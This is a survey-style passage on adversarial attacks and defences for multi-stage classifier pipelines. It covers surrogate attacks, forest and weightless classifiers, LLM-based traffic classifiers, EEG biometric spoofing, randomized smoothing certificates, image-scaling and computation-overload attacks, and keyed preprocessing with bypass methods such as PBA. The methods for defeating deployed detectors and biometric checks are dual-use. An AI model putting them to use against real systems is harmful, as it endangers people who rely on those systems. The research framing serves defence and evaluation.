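Sitawarin and colleagues used queries to identify the preprocessing in public models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. They needed about 50 queries on average to identify a crop or a common resizing setting, 70 for a JPEG quality, and 632 for an arbitrary resize. An attacker has to do this only once per system, while attacking a single image may take 10,000 queries.

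Sitawarin and colleagues' summary, that attacks regain the strength they have against the bare model, holds for cropping and nearest-pixel resizing but not for everything they tested. Learned compression still weakened the attack more than fourfold. Chains of stages were also harder to attack. In a targeted test with resizing, cropping and JPEG in sequence, modelling the stages reduced the required change from 283 to 154, while resizing alone required 30 or less. The guessing procedure works only if the real stage is on the attacker's list, and they did not test it on learned stages. They add that a little random noise on the input impeded all the label-only attacks of the time.

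### Training a surrogate

An attacker can do most of the work on a copy of the target. To make the copy, the attacker submits a set of inputs, records the outputs, and trains a differentiable network to reproduce them. In further rounds, the attacker adds queries that show where the copy is still wrong. The attacker then runs PGD or another white-box attack on the copy and submits only the finished examples to the target. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks (2023)* describes methods that don't require the attacker to have any data, because a second network learns to generate useful queries.

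Training the copy can take many queries. If an attacker starts with 1,500 images and doubles the set in each of five rounds, the total is 48,000. But the attacker can then reuse the copy for any number of attacks, and one with similar training data may need no queries at all. The main weakness is that attacks built on the copy may not transfer to the target. Between many speech recognisers, targeted attacks almost completely failed to transfer.

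### A random forest as the last stage

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a pipeline that was meant to rule out gradient attacks. The researchers trained an image network, then replaced its later layers with a random forest of up to 300 decision trees, each of which classifies the input through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. Attackers could approximate the gradients that earlier defences had hidden, but the researchers argued that a forest has no gradient to approximate.

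Their white-box attack never succeeded, but it relied on backpropagation, so it could not have worked on any forest. ZOO's success rate also fell, from 89.7% on the plain network to 5.4% on the pipeline built from AlexNet, although they gave it ten times as many iterations on the pipeline. The quantiser example suggests that this happened because a forest's output changes only in jumps, and ZOO's probes are usually too small to cause one.

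Attacks that don't rely on tiny probes did much better. Ding and colleagues trained surrogates that classified only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and attacked them using FGSM with a budget of 0.1. The resulting images fooled the two forest pipelines 44.9% and 69.7% of the time, compared with 47.2% and 70.3% for the plain networks. The Boundary Attack, limited to 100 steps, needed changes of about the same length for one CIFAR-10 pipeline as for its plain network (5.74 and 5.66), and longer changes for the other (5.87 and 4.58). On MNIST, it needed shorter changes for the forest than for the network. The attack took far more computing time on the forests than on the networks.

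Examples made on the original network fooled the pipelines less than 10% of the time, which is the strongest result in the forest's favour. But these examples were changed only until the wrong class just overtook the right one, so a slightly different classifier could easily still label them correctly. When the forest replaced only the last few layers, the rate rose to 36.9% on AlexNet and 57.3% on the other network. The forest is non-differentiable however many layers it replaces, so the lack of a gradient can't explain the difference.

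Ding and colleagues did not try BPDA, although the removed layers would be a natural stand-in. They knew of a 2016 attack on tree ensembles by Kantchelian and colleagues, but noted that it handled regression trees, while theirs were classification trees. Their surrogate results are enough to reject the claim that removing the gradient stops attackers.

### Lookup tables, network traffic and brain signals

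Some classifiers use step functions at every stage. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies one called WiSARD, which has no weights. It converts each pixel to a thermometer code, splits the bits into groups, looks up each group in a memory table for each class, and predicts the class with the most matches.

A change that crosses no threshold in the code has no effect. If the budget allows at most q groups to change, the correct class can lose at most q matches and a rival can gain at most q, so a lead of more than 2q proves that the image is safe. The classifier was vulnerable outside these protected regions, although random noise with an ℓ2 length of 3 lowered its accuracy on MNIST only from 94.8% to 93.8%. Coutinho and colleagues then used simulated annealing, a form of random search that sometimes accepts a worse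 move to avoid getting stuck. The attack used the class scores, moved one pixel at a time just past its next threshold, and ran for up to 5,000 steps.

With the same budget as the noise, annealing succeeded on 62% of images when the code had one bit per pixel and on 95% when it had six. These rates probably understate how well annealing can do. The search began at a temperature where even the worst possible move had an 82% chance of being accepted, so much of the search was close to undirected.

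Attacks transferred from a surrogate network did worse. They fooled the surrogate at least 89% of the time, but only 4% to 40% of the successful examples also fooled WiSARD. The transfer rates were lowest with one bit per pixel, partly because that encoding gives real protection against small changes. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.15, and only 2.9% of pixels were close enough to the single threshold for such a change to flip their bit. Annealing could make larger changes to fewer pixels.

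The study also applied surrogate attacks to WiSARD network intrusion detectors. With a budget of 0.3 on features scaled from 0 to 1, FGSM lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Random changes lowered it by 24 to 27 points, so most of the damage required no gradient from any model.

Random changes also explain much of the attack's success in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026). The targets were seven large language models that read a connection's statistics as text, a tree ensemble called LightGBM, and a small neural network. The attacker never queried them. Li trained a different tree ensemble, XGBoost, on the same kind of data and attacked that, changing only features that the sender of the traffic controls.

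XGBoost has no useful derivative, so Li estimated one by finite differences and ran PGD for 20 steps. With 20 controllable features, this took 420 queries, all to the attacker's own model. Depending on the dataset, 29% to 69% of the examples fooled the language models and 8% to 48% fooled LightGBM, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of each feature's range.

Two combinations mostly failed. A greedy attack, which changes the most effective feature at each step, had success rates as low as 0.5% on the language models, probably because it exploited quirks of XGBoost. PGD succeeded on the neural network less than 7% of the time on four of the five datasets. Li attributes this to poor transfer from trees to neural networks and does not treat it as evidence of robustness.

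In a control test on one language model and one dataset, the guided attack succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random changes of the same size. When the prompt presented the same statistics in JSON, random changes did as well as guided ones or better. The size of the change also mattered little. On the most vulnerable dataset, raising the budget from 1% to 50% increased the success rate only from 71% to 76%. These models seem unstable under almost any change, so the attack's success is weaker evidence of the surrogate's quality than the headline figures suggest. Li also did not check whether the altered statistics describe traffic that could exist.

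The main attack in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) uses only the target's "accept" and "reject" answers. The target identifies people from electrical activity at the scalp. It calculates how the signals from each pair of electrodes vary together and compares the result with a stored template. The attacker tries to pass off a recording of someone else as the enrolled person's.

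The attack chooses among eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or mixing one channel into another. Before each of 1,000 submissions, it picks the alteration with the highest value of

average reward + √(2·ln t / N)

where t counts all submissions so far and N counts those that used this alteration. The second term favours alterations that the attack has rarely tried. The reward is higher for acceptance and for smaller changes. The table compares the attack with submitting the other person's recording unaltered, at a threshold meant to reject about 10% of genuine attempts.

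| Task during recording | Datasets tested | Unaltered recordings accepted | Accepted under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a rapid series of images | 2 | 10.3% and 11.1% | 13.5% and 16.2% |
| Imagining hand movements | 2 | 0% and 7.4% | 0% and 5.4% |
| Resting | 4 | 81–90% | 76–86% |

The attack helped only in the first row, and the smaller of the two gains is about the size of its standard error. The high acceptance rate for resting recordings is a failure of the system itself, because every alteration available to the attack made acceptance less likely than leaving the recording unchanged.

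Tapal and Bagley also tried two neural networks that generate alterations, one of them trained using a differentiable surrogate. On the image-watching data, at most 3% of either network's recordings were accepted, a lower rate than for the main attack. Against a different classifier on the same data, the networks did better, with about 20% accepted compared with 1% for the main attack. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks could have judged either system safe, depending on the attack.

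The surrogate attack reached 11.4% on one of the hand-movement datasets, mostly because of 6 of the 20 people. Apart from that result, those systems withstood every attack tested. But their calculations are differentiable, so an attacker with the code could use the exact gradient. Tapal and Bagley leave that test to future work.

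## Stages that protect and stages that add weaknesses

A stage makes a pipeline robust only if it removes the adversarial examples. Before the classifier decides, the stage must either erase every change the attack budget allows or provably limit how far those changes can move the decision.

Complete erasure is hard to achieve, as rounding shows. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.25 apart, the attacker can change each input value by at most 0.03, and the values are spread evenly. Then 76% of the values are too far from a rounding boundary to cross it, so no attack can alter what the classifier receives from them. But the attacker can use the other 24%. With 10,000 values, the chance that all of them are out of reach is below one in 10^1,000.

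Erasure works better when inputs cluster far from the boundaries, as pixels do in a scan of black print on white paper. A threshold at 0.5 then restores almost every pixel exactly. The lookup-table classifier WiSARD gained some real protection from such a threshold, but a change of 0.15 could still flip about 23 of the 784 pixels in an average MNIST digit. Proving that the digit is safe requires a bound on the combined effect of these flips.

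### Voting under noise

Such bounds are hard to compute for large neural networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. They proved a guarantee for randomised smoothing, a method that doesn't require analysing the network. Earlier papers had proposed the method but with looser guarantees.

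1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Classify each noisy copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

If the winning label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner. R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

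The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original input and one around the attacker's version. If the attacker's change is short compared with the noise, the clouds overlap heavily, so their votes cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes for a given change δ. With two labels, it is one whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and it still gives the original label with probability

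Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can reduce the winner's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and the share can't fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.64. The formula can't give a larger guaranteed radius, because the worst-case classifier's output changes just beyond 0.64.

This argument doesn't use gradients. The theorem applies to any classifier, deterministic or random, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes bounds that depend only on the class probability and the radius, regardless of architecture. The guarantee also holds for any method of attack, including gradient-free attacks and attacks not yet invented.

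The decision based on the linear score with 10,000 inputs flips when the score rises by 1.5. If a quantiser with levels 0.25 apart comes first, an attacker can cause this rise by pushing the 600 inputs nearest a quantiser boundary just across it, a change with an ℓ2 length of only 0.21. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 prevents this attack, provided that the levels continue below 0 and above 1 so that the quantiser does not cut off noisy values. The noise typically moves the score by about 0.5, the original label wins about 99.85% of the votes, and no change with an ℓ2 length below 1.48 can alter the result. The quantiser has no usable derivative in either case, but this alone only makes the system resist gradient attacks. Adding smoothing makes it robust to any change up to a known ℓ2 length.

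Smoothing can even give the attacker a better gradient, because averaging over the noise evens out the quantiser's jumps. An attacker could then use EOT to estimate how the vote shares respond to the input, though this doesn't help within the certified radius.

The true probabilities are unknown for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from up to 100,000 votes per image and used a lower bound for p_A. They accepted a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius. The number of votes also limits the radius. If all 100,000 votes agree, the bound on p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, compared with 1.5σ for 100 unanimous votes.

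### Denoisers that carry the guarantee

Smoothing is useful only if the classifier can recognise noisy images, and ordinary classifiers do this badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the system counts the resulting labels.

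The guarantee also holds for a denoiser followed by a classifier, or any longer chain, because the theorem makes no assumption about the function whose outputs are counted as votes. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than recognising or removing the attacker's change because the defender knows the noise's distribution.

Salman and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small statistical risk, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For a standard ImageNet classifier at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. When they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, without access to the protected classifier's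 weights, certified accuracy reached 31%. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

Gu and Rigazio's denoising autoencoder was a similar stage, but it made their classifier easier to attack. Their system had no added noise and no vote at run time. The proof depends on both, and the denoiser keeps accuracy high enough to make the proof useful.

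Better denoisers improved the results considerably. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either. They used a single denoising step because the usual series of steps tended to add details that changed what the picture showed. The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet.

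| Noise σ | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the limit on the certified radius. With the 10,000 votes per image that Carlini and colleagues used on ImageNet, σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most about 0.8, so a zero at a budget of 1.0 does not mean that attacks of that size would always succeed. The two best-known figures, 71.1% at a budget of 0.5 and 29.5% at 2.0, belong to different systems. A user has to choose one noise level, and the system that reaches 29.5% misclassifies 40% of unaltered images.

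### What the guarantee costs

The classifier in that table gets 88.6% of ImageNet images right on its own. Even the lowest noise level reduces accuracy by about six percentage points, and the highest reduces it by nearly 29.

The certified budgets are also small. An ℓ2 length of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8. Changing all 150,528 values in an ImageNet image of the usual size by 8 levels gives a length of 12.2, far beyond anything in the table. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by a third of a brightness level. These guarantees therefore can't replace the tests with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels that researchers usually run.

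DiffPure has the same problem. Researchers attack it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels in each pixel value. Changing every value by 8 levels moves the image a distance of about ten standard deviations of DiffPure's noise. A vote over DiffPure's outputs with 100,000 samples could certify at most 3.8 standard deviations, so it has no guarantee against attacks of that size.

The other large drawback is computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Diffusion models can take much longer. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports 52 minutes for a single image with DensePure, which runs several denoising steps and then takes a vote.

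Predicting a label without certifying it is much faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, but the system then gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 votes, that fell to 1%. They point out that an attacker can exploit this by finding a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie, so that the system often gives no answer. The theorem guarantees that the winning label stays the same within that radius, but not that a small number of votes will be enough to identify it.

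### Improvements since 2022

Lei and colleagues removed the separate denoiser and trained a single network to give noisy and clean versions of an image similar internal representations. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at larger perturbation budgets, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. So a multi-stage pipeline can provide a robustness guarantee, but it is not necessarily the best way to get one.

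*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) keeps the denoiser and trains the classifier to handle its errors. A denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives images slightly different from those it learned from. The method uses a procedure like PGD to search for the noise whose removal causes the most classification error, then trains the classifier on the resulting images. The paper reports the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to say whether this method or that of Lei and colleagues performs better.

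Another idea is to choose the noise level σ separately for each image. This is risky, because the theorem assumes the same σ throughout the certified region, and an attacker might alter an image so that the system picks a different one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solved this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. A first vote selects σ and a second selects the label. Each vote has its own certified radius, and the guarantee extends to the smaller of the two, with the error probabilities of the two votes added together.

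Their system beats the previous best method of this kind at most budgets and takes about 60% longer than standard smoothing. On ImageNet, it covers four budgets with one system, but at each budget a fixed σ certifies more images. The system certifies 60.6% of images at a budget of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same comparison, a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three budgets, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certifies 24.0% at the last.

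Some recent methods save time by replacing most of the votes with a calculation, which can weaken the guarantee. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates its predictions once on sample images. The guarantee then holds with high probability across images like those in the sample, and the radius for a particular image is no longer based on votes for that image.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how the noise would spread through a linear approximation of the model. It reports certification almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ1 budget of 3.0 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), it reports 81.0% certified accuracy, while the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. This approach needs care in a pipeline because if a stage rounds its input, its exact linear approximation is flat, so the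 noise would seem to disappear and almost any radius would look safe. Counting real votes avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's derivatives.

### Camera processing

Most vision systems in use have no such proof, but some of their stages change the attacker's task. One such stage is the camera's image processor. Attacks that Phan and colleagues designed against one processor did not affect the same classifier when it received images from a different processor.

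*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) uses camera processing as a defence. A neural network estimates the raw sensor readings from the incoming picture. Two processors, one a neural network and the other conventional software without a usable derivative, then each turn the estimate back into a picture. The classifier receives a blend of the two pictures, with 70% of the weight on the neural processor's.

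On ImageNet, with a ResNet-101 classifier and a budget of 4 brightness levels, the defence gave 66% accuracy on PGD examples, compared with 50% for the best of six other input transformations. These attacks were oblivious to the defence, since Zhang and colleagues built the examples against the classifier alone. Under BPDA, the defence kept 38.9% accuracy, and none of the other six kept more than 6.4%. The defence also helped an object detector and a network that labels every pixel, without retraining.

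Part of the benefit seems to come from the statistics of real sensors. When Zhang and colleagues trained the stages on synthetic sensor data, accuracy on PGD examples fell from 66% to 47%. But the 38.9% accuracy under BPDA could be much too high. They added the conventional software because an attacker with the weights could differentiate the two networks. Such an attacker can still do that, and the neural processor is an obvious substitute for the software because both do the same job. Removing the software from the blend lowered accuracy on FGSM examples only from 66.0% to 65.4%, so an attack that ignored it would probably work almost as well.

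### Repeated frames and memory

A car's camera captures the same traffic sign in many frames, so an attack that works on only one frame may not affect the car. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second can first read a stop sign from 60 metres away and needs 22.5 metres to brake. It has to detect the sign within the first 37.5 metres, which it covers in 2.5 seconds, or 75 frames at 30 frames per second. An attacker has to hide the sign during those frames, after which the car can no longer stop in time.

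An attack's success rate depends on how the system combines frames. The table compares two rules for combining them, assuming each frame is independent. It covers an attack that hides a real sign, which succeeds on 98% of frames, and one that makes the system detect a sign that isn't there, which succeeds on only 2%.

| Rule | Real sign stays hidden | False sign accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Remember any single detection | 22% | 78% |
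| Require three detections in a row | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Remembering every detection makes it much harder to hide a sign and much easier to fake one. Requiring confirmation has the opposite effect. Neither rule makes the system more robust in general, and testing against only one of these attacks would make one of the rules look like an excellent defence.

Real frames are not independent, since a sticker that fools the detector at 40 metres will often fool it at 39 metres too. If the attack works on the whole approach or fails on all of it, memory makes no difference, and the attack succeeds against the car as often as against a single frame. If the sticker works only at some distances or angles, memory helps a lot. An average success rate per frame therefore can't predict whether the car will stop, so a system-level test has to record that directly.

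Tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, can also prolong an error after the attack ends. Suppose a tracker predicts where each object will appear next and accepts a detection only if it is within 25 pixels of that point. It updates its speed estimate by moving it halfway towards the latest apparent speed. The car ahead is stationary in the picture, at position 0. In one frame, the attacker shifts the detected position to 20. The tracker accepts this and now estimates a speed of 10 pixels per frame, so it predicts the car will be at 30 in the next frame. The detector then correctly reports the car at 0, but the tracker rejects this detection because it is 30 pixels from the prediction. The old track keeps drifting away, and the system has to start a new one for the real car.

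In this example, altering a single frame is enough. If the attacker had instead made the car vanish for that frame, the tracker would have kept predicting position 0 and matched the car again immediately. The best attack on the detector may therefore not be the best attack on the whole system. An attacker who knows about the tracker would choose the small shift, even though it causes a less severe error in the detector.

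### Weaknesses in resizing

Some stages create weaknesses that the classifier does not have, as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder did. Image resizing allows a more drastic attack.

Nearest-pixel resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side uses only about 4.8% of the original pixels. An attacker can replace those pixels with the pixels of a different picture. A person viewing the full-size image sees the original with a pattern of specks, but the classifier receives the other picture intact after resizing.

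This is an image-scaling attack. It needs no gradient and no knowledge of the classifier. It works even on a perfectly robust classifier, because the classifier correctly labels the picture it receives. The attack is less visible in larger originals because the resizer keeps a smaller share of their pixels, only 0.3% when the original is 4,096 pixels on each side. The pixel changes can be large, so the attack would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, but such a budget only approximates what a person would notice.

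Resizing by averaging removes most of this weakness. If each output pixel is the average of the roughly 21 original pixels it covers, an attacker who wants to change it by 100 levels must change those original pixels by 100 levels on average. The attacker can no longer hide the second picture in a few pixels that a viewer would overlook. Bilinear resizing without prior blurring gives intermediate protection, because it uses at most four original pixels for each output pixel.

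### Overloading a pipeline

A pipeline can also fail by becoming too slow, and certificates for its labels don't rule this out. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied pipelines in which one model decides how much work later models receive. In its traffic-monitoring example, a detector finds people and cars, then sends each person to a face recogniser and each car to a number-plate reader. Processing a car takes about 32 times as much computation as processing a person, so an attacker who makes the detector report hundreds of non-existent cars can overload the system without attacking the plate reader.

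The attack first estimates, for each route through the pipeline, how much an altered input could increase computation, which depends on how much computation each model uses and how many items reach it. It then uses gradients to change the image to send more work along the most vulnerable route. In the main tests, the ℓ∞ change to the image was limited to 4% and the attacker knew all the models. The table compares the increase in computation with the increase from the strongest of three existing attacks on the detector alone.

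| Pipeline | Best detector-only attack, computation | AESOP, computation | AESOP, running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103× | 983× | 87× |
| Wildlife cameras | 22× | 2,028× | 419× |
| Smart home | 7× | 870× | 2× |
| Expressway surveillance | 117× | 2,407× | 263× |
| Missing-child alerts | 112× | 622× | 5× |

For traffic monitoring, the main results in *AESOP* list an increase of 329×, but a later test gives the same computation and running time for a version aimed at people instead of cars. The table uses the figures for the version aimed at cars. The smart-home and missing-child pipelines slow down much less because they end in a large language model, which takes most of the running time with or without an attack.

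Attacks that worked against one component did not always work against the whole system. Phantom Sponges, an existing attack, floods a detector with candidate objects. On the smart-home pipeline, it reduced total computation to 73% of the normal amount because the extra objects did not reach the stages that need heavy computation.

The huge increases in the table are weak evidence about real systems, since these five pipelines used untrained or partly trained models. Li and colleagues also built a traffic pipeline from fully trained models. Ten altered images produced 9,315 requests to the plate reader, compared with 6 for the unaltered images. Throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second, and total computation rose 66-fold, which is far below 2,407-fold but enough to make the system useless. When only one image in 100 was an attack, throughput still fell by about half.

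The attacker may not need the target's weights. When Li and colleagues tried images made on a substitute detector on two other detectors in the original five pipelines, the images increased computation by 3.6 to 58 times.

Ordinary safeguards only changed how the trained pipeline failed. Ignoring low-confidence detections still left 5,576 plate requests, because the attack produces high-confidence ones. Short queues that drop excess work raised throughput to between 0.29 and 0.40 images per second but discarded over 96% of the detections. Li and colleagues conclude that such a system would miss 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. That is plausible if every frame is altered, since the queues drop real and false detections alike. They did not test the queues on a mix of ordinary and altered frames, where the loss could be smaller.

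Adding noise or blurring the image helped more. With one altered image in 100, noise cut the plate requests from 999 to 242, compared with 64 without an attack. But the altered images were apparently not designed to survive these filters, and an attacker who used EOT would probably do better. A filter trained to recognise attacks caught the single altered image in three runs out of five.

Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, limiting how much work each route may receive so that a flood of false cars cannot use up the whole system's capacity. This would protect the face recogniser from a backlog of cars, but the plate reader would still have to discard some detections and could not distinguish real cars from false ones.

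## What secrecy and complexity cost an attacker

Many pipelines make adversarial examples harder to find without eliminating them. The attacker may have to work out which stages a system uses, build a stand-in for each, or run a diffusion network 200,000 times to alter one image. Researchers disagree about whether this extra work counts as security.

Security through obscurity means relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a system works. Cryptographers have distrusted it since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people learn a system's design, including its engineers and anyone who buys the product and takes it apart, and the owner can't easily replace it after a leak. A key, by contrast, is a short random number that few people need to know and that the owner can change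 in minutes.

A pipeline can be hard to attack because its design is secret, because it uses a secret key, or because it is complicated. MagNet relied partly on a secret choice of autoencoders, and Carlini and Wagner beat it by training their own autoencoders. DiffPure doesn't rely on secrecy, but its long chain of denoising steps made it hard to test properly. Other researchers tried to satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle by giving the classifier a secret key.

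### Keyed preprocessing

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed a stage that transforms each input with a secret key before it reaches a classifier trained on inputs transformed with the same key. Each self-driving car, for example, would have its own key and classifier. In *Robustification of Deep Net Classifiers by Key Based Diversified Aggregation with Pre-filtering*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) state the assumption behind such defences, that the attacker knows the architecture, the defence and the training data, but not the key.

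The best-documented version is in AprilPyone and Kiya's *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020). They cut each image into square blocks and apply the same change, determined by a secret key, to every block. One variant shuffles the values within each block. Another, bit flipping, inverts half of the values, so a brightness of 10 becomes 245. A third encrypts half of them.

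With encryption and blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, their CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 92.30% of unaltered images and 91.48% under PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels. A network trained with a fast form of adversarial training was right on 46.44% under the same attack. The attacker in these tests had the weights and knew the algorithm but had to guess the key, so the 91.48% was measured against attacks that used a wrong key. The journal version, *Block-Wise Image Transformation With Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2021), states that the defence "obfuscates gradients in the absence of the secret key". Its security therefore depends on whether an attacker can succeed without the key.

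The number of possible keys is a poor guide to security. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) counts n! ways to shuffle a block of n values. A colour block of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values, which gives about 10⁶¹ keys, too many to try them all. The table shows AprilPyone and Kiya's results for bit flipping on CIFAR-10, with the number of possible flipping patterns calculated from the block size.

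| Block size | Possible patterns | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD success with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 95.3% | 9.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 × 10¹³ | 93.4% | 4.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 4 × 10⁵⁶ | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 10²²⁹ | 92.7% | 99.0% |

With the smallest blocks, an attacker who has the weights could try all 924 patterns on 100 labelled images each and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. That takes fewer than 100,000 classifications. Flipping is differentiable once the pattern is known, so PGD should then work as well as it does on an ordinary network. The 9.6% success rate comes from an attack that didn't search for the key.

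With the largest blocks, an attacker faces far too many patterns to try them all, but almost any guess works. This is probably because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. When the pattern repeats only every 16 pixels, those filters are applied to many different local patterns and have to learn features that work with most of them, including those a wrong key produces.

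### Why the key does not work like a cipher's

A partly correct key can be enough to fool a classifier. With a good cipher, a key with a quarter of its bits wrong produces garbled output that doesn't reveal how close the guess was. Suppose a keyed stage flips the sign of half of the 10,000 inputs to the linear score, and the attacker knows the weights but not which inputs flip. There are about 10^3,008 possible keys. A random guess is right for about half of the inputs, so the usual shifts of 0.03 cancel out. If the guess is right for 75% of them, 7,500 shifts raise the score by 0.0003 each and 2,500 lower it by the same amount, for a total increase of 1.5, which is enough to flip the decision.

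Because a partly correct key gives partly correct results, an attacker can also improve a guess step by step. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) describes such an attack on a stolen model. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its elements, and keeps the swap if the model's accuracy goes up. A block of 48 values has only 1,128 pairs to try. The attack isn't guaranteed to find the correct key, but judging from the linear example, the attacker may not need it.

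The attacker can also bypass the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this, Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), which requires the classifier's weights and training data.

1. Put a new, trainable network where the keyed stage used to be.
2. Freeze the classifier's weights.
3. Train the new network until the classifier labels ordinary training images correctly.
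4. Run PGD through the new network and the classifier, then submit the results to the real system.

PBA works without running the keyed stage, because the classifier's weights already contain much information about the inputs it expects. AprilPyone and Kiya had argued that nobody could extract their key from the model. That may be true, but PBA doesn't extract it. Rusu and colleagues report that PBA invalidated an earlier keyed defence. They also warn that cryptographic principles alone don't prevent efficient attacks, citing AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel shuffling.

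Rusu and colleagues' own defence, LINAC, held up better. For each image, it trains a tiny network to output the colour at any pixel position, then passes that network's internal values to the classifier. A secret 64-bit key sets the tiny network's starting weights and the order of its training. Trying every key at a million per second would take about 580,000 years. PBA found more adversarial examples for LINAC than other attacks did, but LINAC still hindered it. Rusu and colleagues published the code and weights but did not claim that the classifier is robust, which is sensible because only they have attacked it.

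Modern ciphers remain secure when an opponent can have messages of their choice encrypted. But a keyed classifier's outputs on chosen inputs directly help an attacker, even if the key and the weights both stay secret, because a gradient-free attack needs only those outputs. AprilPyone and Kiya excluded this case by assuming that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, and the attacker in their black-box tests used a key of their own. This assumption is hard to defend for a self-driving car, one of their suggested uses, because the car applies the correct key to every sign an attacker puts in front of it.

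MaungMaung and Kiya later acknowledged in *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (2021) that keyed defences had worked against gradient-based attacks but not gradient-free ones, and proposed a vote among several models with different keys. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that such a vote beat both earlier keyed defences and conventional ones under three black-box attacks. A vote makes the output less informative, but the attacker can still query the ensemble as a whole.

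Keys are also harder to replace in a classifier. AprilPyone and Kiya accept that a secret must be easy to change, but changing theirs means retraining the model, which took 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) produces many keyed models from a pre-trained one to reduce this retraining.

### Whether a slower attack is a smaller threat

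Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that it isn't meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand iterations. They wrote that if adversarial examples take one second to find for one defence and ten seconds for another, the second is no more robust. This follows from the definition of robustness, since the examples exist in both cases. As advice to defenders, it also assumes that some attacker will have the time and skill to find them, or will get them from someone who does.

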